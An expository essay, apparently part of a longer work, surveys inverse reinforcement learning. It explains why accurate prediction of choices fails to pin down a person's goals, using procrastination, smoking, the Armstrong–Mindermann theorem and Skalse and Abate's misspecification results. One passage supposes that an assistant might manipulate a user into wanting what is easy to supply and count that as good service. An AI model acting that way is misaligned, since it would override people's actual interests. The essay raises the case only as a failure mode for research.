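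Peter Turchin, in *Human Unpredictability Is Overrated*, treats Centaur as one sign that people are more predictable than they like to think. He adds that predictability depends on the kind of behaviour. One can be confident that an employee will be in the office at nine on Monday, but not about major life decisions. His example fits poorly with the claim that models capture broad goals but miss moment-to-moment actions, since a specific act at a specific time is easier to predict here than a major life decision.

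The dispute is over what Centaur has learned. Binz and colleagues propose it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single account of how people perceive, remember and decide. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts remarkably well and that its internal representations seem to align more closely with human behaviour during training. But it objects to inferring a theory of cognition from these results, because that inference treats matching behaviour as a sign of matching mechanisms.

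A hypothetical experiment shows why that step is risky. Suppose a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and picks the same one as last time on 80% of trials. A model that only copies the previous choice will be right 80% of the time without representing the payouts or the wish to win. A model that estimates the payouts and picks the machine with the higher estimate might be right only 75% of the time, yet be closer to what the participant is doing. Better internal alignment doesn't show that a model chooses the way the participant does, because any network trained to predict choices will probably come to represent whatever helps it predict them.

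As with Ana's café, a change of circumstances would distinguish the two models. If the experimenter announces that she has just swapped the machines, only the copying model's prediction will stay the same. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicts choices well in experiments whose cover story or structure differs from those in its training data, which is some evidence that it does more than copy. But people may choose as usual under a new cover story, so a more informative test would change something that should make a person with the same goal act differently.

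## Postponed tasks and smoking: when accurate prediction yields the wrong goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that represents what a person wants, unlike a model that predicts a gambler's next choice by copying the last one. Nobody can observe a person's reward function directly to check the inference. Training only improves the model's predictions of actions, so the model will keep a wrong goal if that goal predicts them well. Steinhardt and Evans describe three people whose goals a model could get wrong in this way: Alice, who puts off a task; someone who does dull work for a distant goal; and Bob, who smokes.

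### Eight days of waiting

Alice has nine days to write a paper, and each day she can either work or wait. She loses 1 unit of reward by working. Finishing earns her a reward of R the next day, minus 0.1 for each day she waited, but she gets no reward if she misses the deadline. She waits for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. The modeller knows the penalties and the deadline but has to infer R, which measures how much she cares about finishing. The numbers come from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan.

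A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never, because waiting only shrinks the reward. A model of noisy optimality uses the Boltzmann rule to allow for mistakes, and infers β along with R. Its prior gives equal probability to eight values of R, 0.5 and the whole numbers from 2 to 8, so the prior probability that the paper is worth the work is 87.5%. β can take five values, from 0.1 (almost random) to 1,000 (almost perfect).

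If R is 0.5, the model gives waiting on the first day a probability of 0.839. If R is 2 or more, that probability is only 0.184, and nearly all of it comes from versions of Alice with a β of 10 or less. When she waits, the probability that the paper isn't worth the work to her rises from 12.5% to 0.839 / (0.839 + 7 × 0.184), or 39%. The same calculation for the later days gives these figures:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
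|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave to waiting | 27% | 61% | 74% | 85% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| Probability, after she waits, that the paper isn't worth the work to her | 39% | 59% | 76% | 87% | 94% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The model's predictions improve every day while its estimate of her goal gets worse. On the last morning it assigns a 0.5% probability to her writing the paper, and she writes it. The model then infers that her choices are close to random, since only someone who chooses very noisily would pass up a good option eight times and then take it. Its estimate of R returns to roughly where it started. It would also predict that she writes her next paper within the first few days, because someone with a roughly 50% chance of writing each morning has less than a 1% chance of waiting eight days in a row.

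### Why tomorrow looks better

People who care about a task often leave it to the last minute, and hyperbolic discounting is one explanation. It gives a reward that is d days away a weight of

1 / (1 + kd)

where a higher k means more impatience. Exponential discounting, which the formula for Q assumes, uses γ^d instead. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, illustrate the difference with money. At k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same person plans to hold out for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes. Exponential discounting never causes such a reversal, because each extra day shrinks every reward by the same factor.

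Suppose Alice has a k of 2 and an R of 4, so that finishing is worth four times what the work costs. Leaving out the small charge for delay, her options on any morning before the last are:

- working today, worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33
- working tomorrow, worth −1/3 + 4/5 = 0.47
- never working, worth 0

She decides to work tomorrow. The next morning the numbers are the same, so she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can no longer postpone it. Working is worth 0.33 and not working is worth 0, so she works. In general, she waits as long as R is below 1 + 2k and still does the work at the end if R is above 1 + k. The charge for delay lowers R only to 3.2 by the ninth day, which is not enough to change this pattern.

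This Alice believes every morning that she will work the next day. Economists call such a person naive, and they call someone who foresees the change of mind sophisticated. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Membership costs 1, exercising a day later costs 16, and the benefit a day after that is 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 beforehand. Once the person has the membership and it is time to exercise, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person therefore joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated person with the same preferences doesn't join.

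Steinhardt and Evans's second model of Alice allows for naive discounting, with equal probability on k values of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, where 0 means no discounting. After eight days of waiting, it gives only about a one-third probability that the paper isn't worth the work to her, compared with 99% for the first model. It gives her about a 20% chance of working on the last day. That figure isn't higher because the model also allows for the possibility that she doesn't care about the paper or is too impatient to work even then. Once she has written the paper, the model's average estimate of R is about 6, compared with 4.4 before the first day, and it can explain her behavior without assuming that she acts very erratically.

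### The same delay from different wants

The correction works partly because the modeller fixed the effort of the work at 1. Suppose instead that the effort is unknown, and that two people with a k of 1 keep skipping an optional task. For the first, the task takes 1 unit of effort today and brings a reward of 1.8 tomorrow, so its discounted value is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. For the second, it takes 0.1 units and brings no reward, so its value is also −0.1. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives both people the same probability of skipping it. But if a friend pushed them to do the task, the first would be better off by 0.8, ignoring discounting, and the second would be worse off by 0.1.

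Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is common. In nearly every task that is sure to end within a fixed number of steps, a reward function other than the person's own fits their behaviour exactly, even if the modeller knows their discount function and has unlimited data. Someone who discounts exponentially would act differently under the two reward functions, unless they discount the first step by the same amount as the person being modelled.

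A deadline also helps the modeller. Hyndman and Bisin (2021) analyse a person who has one task to finish and whose cost of effort varies randomly over time. Without a deadline, naive hyperbolic discounters never finish, and sophisticated ones behave just like people with consistent preferences and a smaller reward for finishing. The modeller therefore can't tell from the sophisticated discounters' timing whether they discount heavily or care less about finishing.

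Hyperbolic discounting isn't the only reason people delay tasks. Chebolu and Dayan, in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, distinguish several types of procrastination with different possible sources, and their title indicates that some delay may be a sensible decision. A modeller who considers discounting could therefore still miss the right explanation.

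*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) tried to learn the planner from the data instead of listing biases in advance, with mixed results. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the method needed a planner that a computer could adjust gradually, and replacing an exact planner with this approximate one reduced the accuracy of the estimates far more than learning improved it.

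### Ninety-nine dull days

Next-action accuracy wouldn't have shown which model described Alice better. Both wrongly expected her to work on the first day and wait on the ninth, and both were right about the seven days in between. The log score does distinguish them, since the discounting model gave her whole sequence of choices roughly 100 times as much probability as the other model did. Most of that difference came from the higher probability it gave to last-minute work.

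A model with the wrong goal can predict a person's actions more accurately than a model with the right one. In Steinhardt and Evans's second case, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but if it wrongly predicts two days off, it is right on only 98.

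The log score again changes the comparison, in a way that depends on the probabilities the models assigned when they were wrong. A model's loss is the sum of −ln(p) over all the days, where p is the probability it assigned to what happened that day. Loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss means a better log score.

| Model | Days right | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys dull work: 99% sure of it every day | 99 | 5.60 |
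| Correct goal: gives the right action 98% every day | 100 | 2.02 |
| Correct goal: 98% sure every day, but wrong on two days | 98 | 9.80 |
| Correct goal: 50% on four days, two of which it guesses wrong, and 99.5% on the rest | 98 | 3.25 |

Day 100 accounts for 4.61 nats of the first model's total loss of 5.60. The model in the second row never predicts the wrong action, and its loss is much lower. It could assign up to about 5.4% probability to the wrong action every day before its loss reached 5.60. A goal model that is wrong on 2% of days and equally confident on all of them does worse on both measures than the model with the wrong goal. To get a better log score, it has to be less confident on the days when it might be wrong, as the model in the last row is.

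A more direct test is to predict what the person would do if circumstances changed. If a shortcut to the goal opens up on day 50, the first model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans suggest finding the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. A score averaged over 100 ordinary days gives such predictions very little weight.

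### What happened with grammar

Detailed enough predictions might still distinguish the correct goal from the wrong one. Someone studying for an exam will skip chapters that aren't on it, while someone who simply likes studying has no reason to. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as a reasonable objection but point to a field in which a similar expectation failed.

Long-term plans may matter as rarely for predicting a person's next action as grammatical structure does for predicting the next word. Linguists describe a sentence as a tree of nested phrases. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb is plural because it belongs with "keys". A model that predicts each word from only the previous two would use "the cabinet" and may well predict "is". Models that represented the tree should therefore have predicted words better, but when Steinhardt and Evans wrote, the most successful language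 models treated text essentially as a sequence. The tree matters only in uncommon cases, such as long or nested dependencies, so predicting those correctly raised the average score only slightly.

Since then, models trained on plain text have moved much further ahead. Today's large language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, without being given a grammar. They can use thousands of earlier words instead of two, so they can easily take "keys" into account. Researchers have also found that these networks represent a good deal of sentence structure internally. The structure therefore does seem to help prediction, even though the models that had it built in did worse.

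A large enough imitation model might come to represent people's goals for the same reason. That wouldn't solve the problem of Alice's paper, because someone would still have to find her goal inside the network and distinguish it from everything else that helps predict what she does, including her impatience.

### Passing the donut shop

Human observers seem to account for weakness of will, which the standard model leaves out. Evans and colleagues tested this with maps of a small neighbourhood that had a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. On one map, a walker takes the shortest route towards the café, passes the farther donut shop and goes in. Someone who had wanted a donut from the start could have gone to the nearer branch. Naive discounting explains this path. On another map, the walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop, which sophisticated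 discounting explains.

In the first experiment, 120 people rated four explanations for one of the walker's two paths. They had already watched the walker go to the café twice and knew the walker had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first path and avoiding temptation highest for the second.

Other participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the first path and 40 for the second. They more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer branch, had wrongly thought the noodle shop was open, or preferred one donut shop to the other. The researchers' model, which infers desires, beliefs and discounting together, agreed with people on the three leading explanations for each path. It ranked temptation lower because temptation produces these paths only if the café is somewhat better than the donuts, but not so much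 better that the walker could easily resist.

The third experiment is the closest to Alice's case. Fifty people saw a walker go to the donut shop twice and take the long route to the café once. A model without discounting infers that the walker prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The discounting model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the participants also thought so.

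Evans and colleagues describe this as agreement, but the evidence is thin. They report a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which includes an even split, and 50 people answering once each would normally give a margin of about 14. The two figures also measure different things, since participants who were all 59% sure of the café would all have chosen it. The result does suggest that people don't simply assume that someone most values what they choose most often. It can't show that the participants were right, because the walker was fictional, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

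### Two reward functions in one person

Hyperbolic discounting gives a person one set of wants and an unusual way of discounting future rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) instead gives the person two reward functions. System 1 is fast and automatic, and it values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and because the person is on a diet, it values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. System 2 makes the decision, but overruling System 1 incurs a penalty of ψ for each unit of reward that System 1 gives up.

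For a snack right now, the donut is worth −1 to System 2 and the smoothie 1 − ψ, so the person picks the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. A delay makes overruling cheaper, because System 1 discounts the future more heavily. If the person chooses now and eats n steps later, the limit is

2 × (γ₂ / γ₁)ⁿ

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two systems' discount factors. With Peysakhovich's values of 0.6 and 0.99, the limit is 3.3 for one step and 5.4 for two. Someone with a ψ of 5 therefore eats any donut within reach but will commit to kale two steps ahead.

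Peysakhovich put simulated people of this kind on a grid with one donut and one smoothie. Those who started in the far corner walked around the donut to reach the smoothie, and those who started beside the donut ate it. He then gave IRL the true discount factors and 50 paths from every starting square. Standard IRL inferred that these people liked donuts, because those who started nearby ate them. An assistant relying on that inference would offer a donut to someone whose System 2 would rather have nothing.

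A model with the correct version of the two systems correctly inferred that only System 1 liked donuts. The versions differ in whether System 1 anticipates that System 2 will overrule it later. A model that wrongly assumed it does still ranked the preferences correctly, but one that wrongly assumed it doesn't inferred the wrong preferences. These tests used no human data. Peysakhovich also has to assume that System 2's rewards are the person's real ones, because the paths give no reason to treat the diet, rather than the donut, as what the person really wants.

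### Fred, Bob and the cigarette

Choices can sometimes provide such a reason. The textbook with Alice's settings also describes Fred, who smokes every day, knows the health effects and has tried to quit several times. If he throws away his cigarettes on Sunday and buys more on Monday, a stable preference for smoking explains why he bought more but not why he threw them away, while a model that includes temptation explains both.

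The behavior of Bob, Steinhardt and Evans's example of a smoker, provides no such evidence. He has smoked for years and would continue even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. Perhaps he is in denial about the risks, or believes that he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted but doesn't value it both correctly predict that he will buy cigarettes tomorrow and would turn down the treatment.

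If Ana's café moved, where she went next would show whether she wanted the coffee or just the walk. No such change would reveal what Bob wants. Steinhardt and Evans argue that standard IRL would miss his true values even with data from an endless series of random counterfactual scenarios, and a more general result shows that even a complete record of anyone's choices isn't enough to identify their values. If Bob stopped smoking after his craving was removed, one theory would imply that his real preference had emerged, and the other that the procedure had given him a new one.

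An economist who defines preferences by choices might answer that nothing is missing, and that Bob values smoking because he would choose it in every scenario. Steinhardt and Evans think most people would disagree when it came to helping him, and would expect an AI assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments, although he would probably accept them. People base that judgement on what they know about addiction, which Steinhardt and Evans doubt anyone could easily write down as formal assumptions.

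They mention a proposal to keep the link between choices and values by counting only choices made after enough reflection. Someone might consult experts, take plenty of time or try each option first. This would probably work for Fred, who already wants to quit whenever he thinks about it. But if Bob spends a month reading about smoking, talks to his doctor and then lights a cigarette, smoking would count as his considered preference, even though he may only be acting on the craving again.

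## A complete record of a person's choices: what assumptions must add

Bob would buy cigarettes in the same situations whether he values smoking or is addicted to something he doesn't value. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned this kind of difficulty into a thought experiment he calls the easy goal inference problem. Suppose someone has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

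The problem is easy only in that it removes every practical obstacle. With such a table for Ana, an observer would know the exact probability of each of her next steps, where her walks end and where she would go if the café moved. The table would pass every prediction test in the earlier cases. Christiano nevertheless thinks the problem is wide open and remains very hard even when the person being modeled makes simple decisions in a toy world.

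### A perfect copy of a club player

If a chess player is about to recapture a piece and overlook a winning move, a perfect model of her will predict the recapture. If she asks the model for advice, it can only recommend the move she was going to play anyway. To help her, someone has to know that overlooking the win was a mistake and that wanting to win wasn't. The rules of chess settle this, but most decisions in life have no such rules.

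More accurate prediction therefore only improves imitation. Christiano argues that inverse reinforcement learning can do more than imitate people only by modelling their mistakes. He calls the model of mistakes "the main affair" because it determines which behaviour a helper should preserve and which it should discard.

He also argues that the usual way of training models can't produce it, because training rewards accuracy, and two accounts of someone's mistakes that predict the same actions get the same score. The accounts in use are very simple and mostly add random noise to rational choice. They work for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but he doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. Writing down all the ways people depart from rationality might be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Even a principled answer to what the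 human brain optimises could be useless, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success.

### Coffee, tea and three planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even a complete record of a person's choices doesn't determine their preferences without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. A pair fits a person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't add anything.

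Suppose Ana always orders coffee at a counter that sells only coffee and tea. At least three pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | How it chooses | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the higher reward | Coffee |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Takes the lower reward | Coffee |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Orders coffee whatever the rewards | Coffee |

In the second row Ana hates coffee and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. This sounds absurd, but no observation of her choices can rule it out. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the best option in any situation into the worst, and the anti-rational planner picks the worst. If the coffee runs out and Ana orders tea rather than nothing, both planners still fit, provided that the first reward function ranks tea above nothing and the second ranks it below. Adding noise doesn't help either. Reversing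 the rewards changes Q to −Q, and an anti-rational Boltzmann planner has −β in place of β, so its action probabilities are proportional to

exp((−β) × (−Q)) = exp(βQ)

which is the original formula.

The fixed rule is compatible with every reward function. For any policy π and reward function R, let p be a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Without some assumption about the planner, a complete record of Ana's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. This is the strongest form of the second claim about agent models.

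Asking Ana what she likes doesn't solve the problem either. Her answer is one more action in the table, and the fixed rule can include saying "I like coffee". It is evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes that she knows what she wants and tries to report it truthfully, and those are assumptions about the planner.

Bayes' rule has the same gap. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, an observer has to average over planners:

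P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum cannot be computed without P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Ramachandran and Amir could use Bayes' rule because they had, in effect, assigned the Boltzmann planner a prior probability of 1.

Researchers already knew about other ambiguities, but these are less serious. Doubling all of Ana's rewards, for example, changes neither her choices nor her preferences. If she were perfectly rational, watching her in enough different environments would resolve much of the rest, but no number of environments would resolve the ambiguity described here.

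An assistant who can't tell which pair is right may serve Ana badly. With the rewards in the table, she gets 2 units less reward from the wrong drink than from the right one. If the assistant chooses by tossing a coin, her average loss is 1 unit whichever drink she wants. If it favors one drink, her average loss is more than 1 unit when she wants the other. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that extends this result to all environments of the kind they study. Whatever the assistant does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function.

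### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't eliminate the theory that Ana is anti-rational, although it seems that it should.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A prior that favours simplicity might halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit in its program. This length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct explanation of Ana is a single symbol. They therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or applying a planner to a reward function, have short programs.

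In such a language, anyone who has a planner and a reward function can produce the policy with a few more instructions, by running one on the other. If c is the length of those instructions, then

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Anyone who has the policy can also turn it into a fixed rule with no reward, again with a few instructions. If these are no longer than c, then

K(fixed rule, 0) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

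This holds for every pair that fits, so the fixed rule is never much longer than the simplest such pair. The same reasoning applies to a rational planner paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. That pair also predicts every action perfectly, and it implies that the person never makes a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the intended pair, the one people would accept as a sensible account of Ana's wants and errors, is considerably longer than these. Such an account has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Which account counts as sensible also depends on who is judging. American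 and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to some well-known choice problems are rational. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating wants from errors without finding one.

These are good reasons to think that the intended pair is complicated, but the argument works only if it is more complicated than the simplest pair that fits. Ana's policy is also enormously complicated, because a brain produces it. If that brain contains something like wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest description of her behaviour may be a description of both. The fixed rule would then have to include the same description, and would be slightly longer than the intended pair.

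Unlike the policy, the intended pair includes how far each choice falls short of the best one available. But this adds to the pair's length only if no short program can calculate the shortfalls from the policy. People have long failed to find such a program, which is some evidence that none exists, though they also searched for centuries before finding short laws of physics. Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

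Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity fails to single out the intended pair, because the anti-rational planner with reversed rewards still fits the same choices. Writing "lowest" in place of "highest" and reversing the sign of every reward needn't make the description any longer. If it doesn't, Ana is about as likely to hate coffee as to love it under the prior. In a language where the reversal took ten extra bits, the ordinary explanation would be about 1,000 times as likely under the prior, but only because of how someone had designed the language, not because of anything about Ana.

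Modifying the prior doesn't work well either. Penalising explanations that take a long time to run doesn't rule out the fixed rule, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex still allows some mixed explanations, such as one in which Ana follows a fixed rule on weekdays and pursues rewards at weekends. Banning anti-rational planners is more sensible, but that is an assumption about people rather than a preference for simplicity.

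### Looking inside the player's head

Christiano's table lists what people do but leaves out evidence of how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls a bet with a very strong hand. Her opponent can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call.

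If she were a computer program, one could read the code to see what she wants. Code that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are good would suggest that she wants money, while code that estimates them from her opponent's manner and calls when they are bad would suggest that she wants him to win. This reading assumes that the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no labels, so someone would have to establish which brain activity represents the chance of winning. In practice, one might watch how she plays when she knows her opponent's cards, but interpreting those games also requires assumptions about how she pursues what she wants.

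The table also lists what Ana would do after someone has manipulated her, such as what she would buy after seeing a misleading advertisement or how she would act while drugged. An assistant that treats all these entries alike could conclude that it has served her well by making her want something easy to supply. Under one pair, the drug changed what she wants, while under another it made her act against what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both pairs can fit the same record.

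### How wrong can the planner be?

Practitioners of inverse reinforcement learning avoid these theorems by choosing a planner in advance, and that planner will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when the modeller has unlimited data. Their weaker standard for harmlessness requires the inferred reward function only to identify the best policies correctly, while the stronger requires it to rank all possible policies correctly.

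| Planner the modeller assumes | When the best policies are still correct | When the whole ranking is still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Only if the assumption is exactly right | No guarantee even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann | If the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If the person is also Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy, a later version of the taxi method | No simple condition | If the person differs only in how much randomness they prefer |

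For example, Ana likes coffee best, then tea, then water. She orders coffee 60% of the time, water 25% and tea only 15%, because tea is at the bottom of the menu. A Boltzmann model fitted to her orders wrongly ranks water above tea. It still ranks coffee first, so an assistant that uses the model to bring her favourite drink will bring the right one.

The condition for the weaker standard allows a lot of carelessness but not habitual mistakes. Alice, who put off her paper for eight days, most often waited when working would have served her better. The Boltzmann model and the other two models have no protection against that kind of error. This is consistent with the noisy-optimality model's inference that she didn't care about the paper.

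The modeller can get β wrong without changing the ranking. But if the modeller is wrong about the discount factor or the beliefs about what actions lead to, none of the three models is guaranteed to identify even the best policies correctly.

An inferred reward can also mislead when everything in the model is right, as with the café and the bench outside it. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee the correct best policies once the effects of actions change. A modeller can therefore safely rely on an inferred reward in changed circumstances only if they have some further reason to prefer one of the reward functions that fit the person's choices, or have also observed the person in other circumstances.

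### A small error in the discount factor

Under the 2023 results, any difference in the best policies counts as a failure, however small its consequences. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the size of the error. They found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they had expected.

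Their explanation uses a choice between going somewhere directly and stopping on the way. Suppose Ana can go straight home after work, which is worth 0, or go to a party first and feel the effects the next day. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the modeller thinks it is 0.91. Here are two possible explanations of why she goes home:

| Explanation | Party tonight | Effects tomorrow | Total value at 0.91 | Total value at 0.90 |
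|---|---|---|---|---|
| She mildly dislikes parties | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| She loves parties but suffers terribly afterwards | 90.2 | −100 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the party has the same total value in both rows, so a modeller who uses that factor can't tell the rows apart. Even if Ana mildly dislikes parties, the modeller may infer that she loves them and suffers afterwards. An assistant who accepts this explanation and later learns her true discount factor will send her to the party.

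The second row adds 0.91 × 100 to tonight's reward in the first row and subtracts 100 from tomorrow's. At a discount factor of 0.91, the two changes cancel. At 0.90, they differ by (0.91 − 0.90) × 100 = 1, which is enough to reverse Ana's decision. Replacing 100 with 10,000 would make the difference 100. Even a smaller error in the discount factor could therefore reverse her decision if the changes to the rewards were large enough.

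A slightly wrong belief about probabilities has the same effect. A bet in which Ana wins or loses 1,000 units is worth nothing if her chance of winning is 50%, but 20 units if it is 51%.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means that the rankings are almost unrelated. They prove that no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is an error of any size in either the discount factor or the assumed effects of actions.

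Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. If Ana values coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that she will choose coffee 50.25% of the time. If she values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0, it predicts 49.75%. A few hundred orders aren't enough to tell these opposite preferences apart. Confusing them hardly matters when the values differ so little, but the same problem arises even when the modeller assumes that rewards have a certain overall size, because large rewards can cancel one another and leave only a tiny difference in behaviour, as at the party.

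All of these are worst cases. A single badly behaved reward function can rule out a guarantee, even if the method would work for almost every real person. Hardly anyone would believe that Ana's party gives her 90 units of reward tonight and takes away 100 tomorrow when her behaviour shows only a difference of 0.8. In the driving and road-crossing tasks of Kim and colleagues, replacing the planner left the inferred rewards fairly similar, but nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so both sets could have been wrong.

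Skalse and Abate point out that a modeller can avoid the bad cases by restricting which reward functions the model considers. If Ana gets a reward only for arriving at the café, no large rewards can cancel each other, and a wrong discount factor doesn't affect the best policies. But the modeller then has to be right that she wants only one thing. A method can thus tolerate an imperfect planner if its assumptions about goals are good enough, but it needs at least one of the two to be good.

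### Paying people to reveal how they plan

If an observer knows the reward in some tasks, only the planner is left to learn in those tasks. An experimenter could pay Ana $5 for picking a red card and nothing for a blue one. If she wants the money and picks red, she isn't anti-rational. After many such tasks, a program could learn how she turns rewards into actions, including her biases, and use that to infer what she wants in tasks where the reward is unknown. Shah and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, where the gain from learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with an approximate one.

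The approach needs at least two assumptions. The first is that we know the reward in the training tasks, but even "Ana wants the money" is a judgement about what she wants. The second is that she plans the same way in other tasks. That might be true of two card games, but Bob could be sensible about money and unable to resist cigarettes. A planner learned from his financial decisions would then misclassify his smoking as a sensible choice.

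Even the fixed rule remains possible in principle, because "pick whichever card pays" is also a rule. The learning program excludes it only if its designers require one planner to explain many tasks with different rewards and prevent the planner from memorising each task.

Another version of the approach needs no known rewards. The program starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it until it fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt of this kind promising. The method assumes that the right explanation lies near the starting point, and this assumption, not evidence, rules out the anti-rational Ana. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, researchers need a compromise between learning from data and building in what they know about human biases.

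### When mistakes are informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan found in *Human irrationality* (2021) that an irrational person can reveal more about their rewards than a rational one, if the observer models the irrationality correctly. In one example, two prizes lie near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever prize is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the prizes. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger prize.

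The information an observation gives about the reward is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the reward, measured in bits. If each prize is equally likely to be the larger one, the rational person's behaviour provides 0 bits and the optimist's provides 1 bit.

Alice's paper gives a similar result. With the same eight equally likely rewards for finishing it as before, a rational Alice behaves in two different ways and a naive Alice whose impatience k is 2 behaves in three:

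| What she does | Rational Alice: rewards that lead to this | Naive Alice with k = 2: rewards that lead to this |
|---|---|---|
| Writes it on the first day | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Writes it on the last day | None | 4 |
| Never writes it | 0.5 | 0.5, 2, 3 |
| Average information gained | 0.54 bits | 1.41 bits |

If the naive Alice finishes at the last moment, an observer who knows her k can conclude that the reward is exactly 4. If the rational Alice finishes on time, the reward could still be any of seven values.

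The gain depends entirely on knowing the bias. An observer who takes the naive Alice for a rational one will misread her delay. One who knows that she is impatient, but not how impatient, has to infer k and the reward together, and several combinations will fit her choices. Chan, Critch and Dragan's finding doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the latter assume that the observer doesn't know the planner. But an observer with a good model of someone's mistakes can learn more about what that person wants than if the person made none.

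### Why people agree about one another

Most people who watched Ana order coffee would say she likes coffee, and almost none would say she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to these people as much as to any computer. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share priors that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these priors normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable want or approximately rational behaviour.

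This explains how ordinary goal inference can work so well without refuting the theorem. Observers of the maze animations agreed closely because they brought similar expectations about efficient movement. Dennett's standard list of basic desires is another such prior. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few assumptions like these would be enough and that data could supply the rest.

Agreement among observers doesn't make their assumptions correct. There is good reason to trust those assumptions about everyday wants, since observers have similar bodies and needs to the person they observe, and someone who hands Ana a coffee usually sees her drink it gladly. Even this check assumes that people who look pleased are pleased. Observers also disagree in the cases where an assistant would most need guidance. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's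 account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after reading an argument for the other side.

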